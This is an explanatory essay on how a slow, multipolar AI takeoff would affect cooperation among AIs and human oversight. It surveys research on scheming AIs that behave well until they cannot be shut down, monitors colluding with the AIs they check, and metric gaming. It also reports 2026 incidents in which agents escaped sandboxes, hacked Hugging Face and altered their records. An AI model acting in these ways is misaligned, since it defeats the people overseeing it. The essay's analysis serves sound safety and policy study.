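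A takeoff with three or four leading AIs would resemble the small population, where an AI can gain by doing slightly less for the group than its rivals. A world with thousands of comparable AIs, which could choose their partners and leave bad ones, would give cooperators a better chance. But the experiment tested only five inexpensive models on one game, with just ten runs under most conditions, and the models could not inspect one another or make binding agreements.

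*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. But in bargaining games, each model demanded an average share between 32% and 51%, however cooperative it was in other games. Two players with demands in that range can usually reach a deal.

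The models also behaved differently when cooperation could no longer bring a future reward. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last of ten rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until the ninth round and never in the tenth. An AI that watched only the early rounds could easily mistake one model for the other. A merger is more like the last round because it can't be repeated.

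Cooperation rates also changed between model generations. The rate for Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%, while the rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, so part of OpenAI's fall is probably due to the size of the models Affonso compared. In a takeoff lasting several years, developers would replace their models many times, and each new version might treat its partners differently.

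Affonso's figures are less reliable than the size of the study suggests. The most advanced models played only against fixed scripts, usually once per combination. The paper also gives a total of 51,906 trials, but describes one set of 54,560 and another of about 3,300. The large differences between models are probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

METR reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had coordinated with one another outside such games, without anyone telling them to. Separate copies can therefore start acting together unexpectedly, although identical copies can also fail to coordinate in an experiment.

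### When each outcome is likeliest

AIs are most likely to merge when they control their own resources, are roughly equal in power, would lose a lot by fighting, and can check that their successor has the agreed goals. Merging also has to offer them more than a good contract would. While companies and governments control the chips, their AIs can't merge without permission. Over the next several years, mergers between companies or allied states are therefore more likely, and these would bring their AIs under one owner without the AIs having to bargain.

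Lasting cooperation needs less trust. It is most likely when the parties gain from trade, the balance of power shifts slowly, and defence is at least as easy as attack. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that under these conditions a well-behaved majority could contain a few hostile AIs, much as societies contain criminals. The experiments suggest that agreements should also be able to survive one party's failure, and that the parties should test each new version of an AI before relying on it. Courts or joint inspectors could help with both, as long as no AI was powerful enough to ignore them.

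Rivalry becomes more likely as these conditions weaken. If a few AIs compete for a fixed supply of chips, hide their strength and change with every update, each has reason to doubt the others' promises. The rivalry could last for years if no AI can defeat a coalition of the rest. AIs with different owners could compete for customers and computing power while trading in everything else, without open war. If takeoff takes several years and the leading developers stay within a few months of one another, this mixture of trade and rivalry seems the most likely outcome for most of that time.

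One entity is most likely to become dominant if its AI doubles in ability several times before the next project can catch up, and if it can turn that ability into power before its rivals unite. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers this fairly unlikely, partly because training a successor takes three to six months, which allows few rounds of improvement in a close race. Much faster training, or AI that could improve greatly without retraining, would weaken that argument. One entity could also become dominant later, through a second transition or because copies of one owner's AI gradually took over most of the economy and no coalition formed to stop them. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* finds it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. If that is right, once one AI, company or country gains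 such an advantage, no other is likely to gain one later.

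## What a slower transition among many AIs changes for people

AIs that keep one another in check don't necessarily protect people. Several rival AIs could remain in balance while people lost their jobs, their influence over governments and eventually their ability to switch the AIs off. A soft takeoff gives people more chances to prevent this than a hard one, but some of those chances run out before the takeoff ends.

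The most obvious benefit of a slower transition is time to notice and correct failures. Suppose it takes three months to discover a serious fault in a widely used AI, and six more to agree on a remedy and apply it. A six-month takeoff would be over before anyone had fixed the first fault, while a six-year takeoff would leave time to fix eight, one after another. But if an AI conceals what it is doing, people may not discover its faults until they can no longer do much about them, even in a slow takeoff.

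A soft takeoff also makes the jump between releases smaller. If some measure of AI ability grows tenfold a year and a company releases a model every three months, each model scores about 1.8 times as high as the last. If it grows tenfold a month, each model scores a thousand times as high, and tests of the old model are a poor guide to the new one. In a hard takeoff, people therefore lose the chance to learn from one model before facing the next. A soft takeoff preserves that chance only if companies release what they build. If a company kept its best models to itself for a year, everyone else would face a tenfold jump even in the slower case.

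Small increases in ability can produce large changes in behaviour. An AI that behaves well because people would otherwise shut it down might stop behaving well if a minor upgrade meant they no longer could. Gradual progress delays the first release whose failure people could not reverse, but it may give no warning of which release that will be.

People also have bargaining power while others need their work. Workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its taxpayers employed. A hard takeoff could remove this power before anyone used it. In a soft takeoff, it shrinks as fewer tasks require humans, and perhaps faster than the number of those tasks. If AI did 90% of the work in an economy, the people doing the remaining tenth could stop production by striking, but nine times as many people would have lost their jobs and might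 be willing to replace them. People would therefore do best to use their bargaining power early to get things that could outlast it, such as shares in AI companies or legal rights that are hard to repeal.

In a slower transition among many AIs, people can use some AIs to check others. In a hard takeoff within one project, the only independent checkers might be people and much weaker AIs. If several developers stay within a few months of one another, a company can usually find a checker almost as capable as the AI it wants to examine. Suppose each checker misses 10% of dangerous plans. Three checkers with unrelated weaknesses would all miss only 0.1% of them, but three with the same blind spot could still miss 10%. Checkers that cooperated with the AI they were examining might report nothing. People will also find it harder to tell whether the checkers are honest as AIs move further ahead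 of them, so a soft takeoff may only delay the point at which people have to trust checkers they can't verify.

### The closing window for action

In September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI and 21 others published the best-known recent case for preparing while there is time, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

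Much of their argument concerns things that AI would speed up unequally. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both use faster AI, so defence might keep pace. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Ord similarly warns that AI's abilities could advance faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

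Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly AI progress might accelerate once AI does all AI research. They use historical estimates of the returns to research and assume that neither computing power nor anything else slows progress. Under these assumptions, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. AI software improves about 13-fold in the first 12 months, by their measure, and another 40-fold in the next five. A law introduced at the start that took a year to pass would come into force just before the largest changes.

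Chan and colleagues also worry that people who stop doing AI research will lose the expertise they need to oversee it. A misaligned AI could then corrupt the development of its successors without anyone noticing. They also fear that AI could weaken checks on power. Courts, parliaments and rival states can restrain someone only if that person can't easily outwit all of them. Rulers also need many officials to carry out their orders, and they would need fewer if AI did that work.

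They do not call for an immediate halt, but they want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, and any incidents involving AI used inside the company. Independent inspectors could work inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator's inspectors do in nuclear power plants. Governments should also prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres, verify international agreements and respond to emergencies. All of this would have to be ready beforehand, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

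One option they suggest is for governments to limit how much AI's capabilities may increase within a given period. This would keep a takeoff soft by law even if a hard one were technically possible. The limit would need a reliable measure of capability, and METR's wide range for Anthropic's acceleration suggests nobody has one yet.

Slowing down would also delay medical cures and other benefits, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its powers by holding back every company except a favoured one. They also list reasons why the danger might be smaller than they fear. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people some warning. It could also speed up safety research, and rivals might copy new methods quickly enough to keep any one party from dominating. Governments could waste the extra time, but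 if they use it to prepare, the case for slowing down is strong.

### When AI pursues what people can measure

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, but he wrote in *What failure looks like* (2019) that the prospect scared him even if people had several years. His first worry is that machine learning is much better at pursuing goals people can measure quickly than goals they can't. It is easier to train an AI to persuade voters, for example, than to help them work out what is true.

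Suppose a city uses AI to run its police and judges the AI by reported crime and by how safe residents feel. The AI could improve both figures by preventing crime, or by discouraging complaints and hiding police failures. If officials notice, they can add a better measure, such as an independent survey of victims, which may work until the AI learns to influence the survey. Christiano expects such fixes to work for a while, but he expects the system to eventually become too complicated for people to repair without help from other AIs, which are also pursuing measurable targets.

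During a slower transition, people may be getting richer, and experts may honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong. There might never be a day when everyone could agree that the situation had become dangerous. A country that slowed its AI development alone would fall behind economically and militarily.

Christiano's second worry is that training could produce AIs that want influence for its own sake. Such an AI would do well in training so that it would be deployed and trusted. It would behave well while people could still replace it, then stop once they could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automated systems. He thinks that failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others in unfamiliar situations where more would fail, possibly including military systems that stopped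 carrying out generals' orders.

Small failures beforehand could alert people to the danger. But Christiano points out that if people fix each one promptly, they may never see a failure large enough to justify expensive reforms. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said they might also be unable to turn back because, once they have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want the change reversed.

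This account is weakest in explaining where the influence-seekers come from. An AI that wants influence scores well in training, but so does one that just wants to do the job well, so scores alone don't favor either. Christiano expects influence-seekers mainly because many goals would lead an AI to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a much narrower target. He also suggests that because developers improve their models gradually, they might get an AI with roughly the right goals before any AI is sophisticated enough to fake them. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

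A soft takeoff should reduce the risk from AIs that deceive people about their goals, since developers would have more time to study AIs that are still bad at pretending. It helps less with the risk that people choose bad measures, because they can do that for decades without any AI deceiving them.

### Companies that serve one another

Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a failure that doesn't depend on any one AI seeking power. It begins with software that helps managers make decisions. The software works so well that companies let it manage their staff directly, and companies that don't use it lose business to those that do. The most automated companies can negotiate with one another fastest, so they increasingly trade among themselves, with mines supplying factories that build robots, which in turn build more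 mines.

Within a few years, this network can operate without buying anything from companies that still rely on people. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so few customers complain. Governments struggle to work out what the companies are doing, and the companies leave countries that regulate them strictly. By the time people realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The network keeps using up farmland, fresh water and eventually breathable air, all of which people need more than machines do.

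Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wants to stop one person from reaching the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan. Similarly, persuading one company to be careful would achieve little if its competitors took its customers.

AIs that did what their companies' shareholders really wanted could still do a lot of damage, although it is hard to see why they would destroy the atmosphere, since shareholders need to breathe. Suppose ten companies can each earn their owners 10 by using a process that harms the owners of all ten companies by 2 each. A loyal AI uses the process because its own owners gain 10 and lose 2. If all ten do so, each company's owners gain 10 and lose 20. Governments deal with problems like this through pollution laws,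 and owners could instruct their AIs to support such laws. Critch's story of companies destroying the atmosphere therefore requires either that people lose control of the companies' AIs or that governments fail to agree on common rules.

One reader thought the essay assumed too much efficiency. Large companies can remain inefficient for years, and customers may turn against those that replace all their workers. This would slow automation and might stop it in industries where companies face little competition. Critch's solution would also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. But if governments did this by letting a few companies dominate, one of those companies could gain control more easily.

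Critch also tells fast versions of his stories. In one, two countries set up systems that retaliate automatically against an attack, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. He notes that a slower war gives people more opportunities to make peace. Slowness helps less when the harm comes from ordinary business, because there is no single moment when someone must intervene.

### Losing influence gradually

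*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from companies to governments and culture. It argues that economies and states mostly serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. Companies have to pay people, who spend the money on things they want. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending.

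Suppose output rises from 100 to 400 while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 15%. Total wages stay at 60, so people have as much money as before. All other income rises from 40 to 340, and its owners may spend much of it on chips, power stations and data centres. People have then lost most of their influence over what the economy produces, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the extra spending also makes land and energy four times as expensive, the same wages buy a quarter as much of them. People might then struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, which is absolute disempowerment.

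A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. AI could also produce most of what people read and watch, and replace some of their friends, which might make it harder for citizens to organise. Automation can also happen faster because people expect it. Workers are reluctant to spend years learning a job that AI may soon take, and employers are reluctant to train them.

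People could notice the change and vote to protect their position, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies gaining from automation would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so losses in one area would weaken people's defences in the others. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough.

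Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account leaves out resistance. All the feedback loops in the account make matters worse, but real societies also contain movements, conflicts and changes of mind that push back. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For instance, if customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A widespread belief that AI was about to make people powerless could similarly provoke strikes, bans or violence long before people lost their power. Jedlička calls such a break a social singularity.

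The prospect of early resistance is a good reason to doubt a smooth slide into powerlessness. Such resistance could also help people, because it would come while others still needed their work. But it might fail, or turn into the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects automated systems to break down. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes of the past depended on human labour and eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. An automated state might not depend on people in this way. Pensioners keep their income and rights without working, but the governments that protect them still rely on people who do.

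### How institutions responded in 2026

The events of 2026 are an early test of whether companies and governments will use the time they have. In July, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

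According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's finding would be a much larger share of a very fast takeoff than of one that lasts years. There were also many smaller failures to learn from. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most with no known real-world harm.

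OpenAI responded partly by pausing training. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

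These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes give up speed for safety, at least briefly. The pauses did not bind other companies, and Anthropic finished training new models during the same months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to pace its progress. ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

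On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring worked, hire independent auditors or evaluators, and have a board committee oversee all this. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing" (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). He also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

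The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* adds that its text allows for the measures to become law later. The use of outside auditors resembles part of what Chan and colleagues proposed a day earlier. But none of the four layers of checks limits how fast a company may improve its AI or requires it to tell the government how much of its research is done by AI.

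The signatories met officials on 3 December to agree on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The table below compares the timetable with METR's trend since 2023, in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every 131 days.

| Step | Date | Months since the July attack | Growth in task length on METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
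| Companies sign the accord | 29 September 2026 | 2.6 | 1.5 times |
| Companies and officials agree on dates | 3 December 2026 | 4.7 | 2.1 times |
| Deadline for internal teams and external auditors | 31 December 2026 | 5.6 | 2.5 times |
| Deadline for minimum standards, target for first board reviews | 31 January 2027 | 6.6 | 2.9 times |

This is fairly quick for an agreement between a government and six rival companies, and the attack was only one of its causes. Even so, if the trend holds, the AIs in the first board reviews will be able to do tasks almost three times as long as the AIs of July could. Institutions this fast could respond about ten times during a six-year takeoff, and later responses could correct the weaknesses of the first. If AI's abilities doubled every week instead, they would double almost 29 times between the attack and the first reviews.
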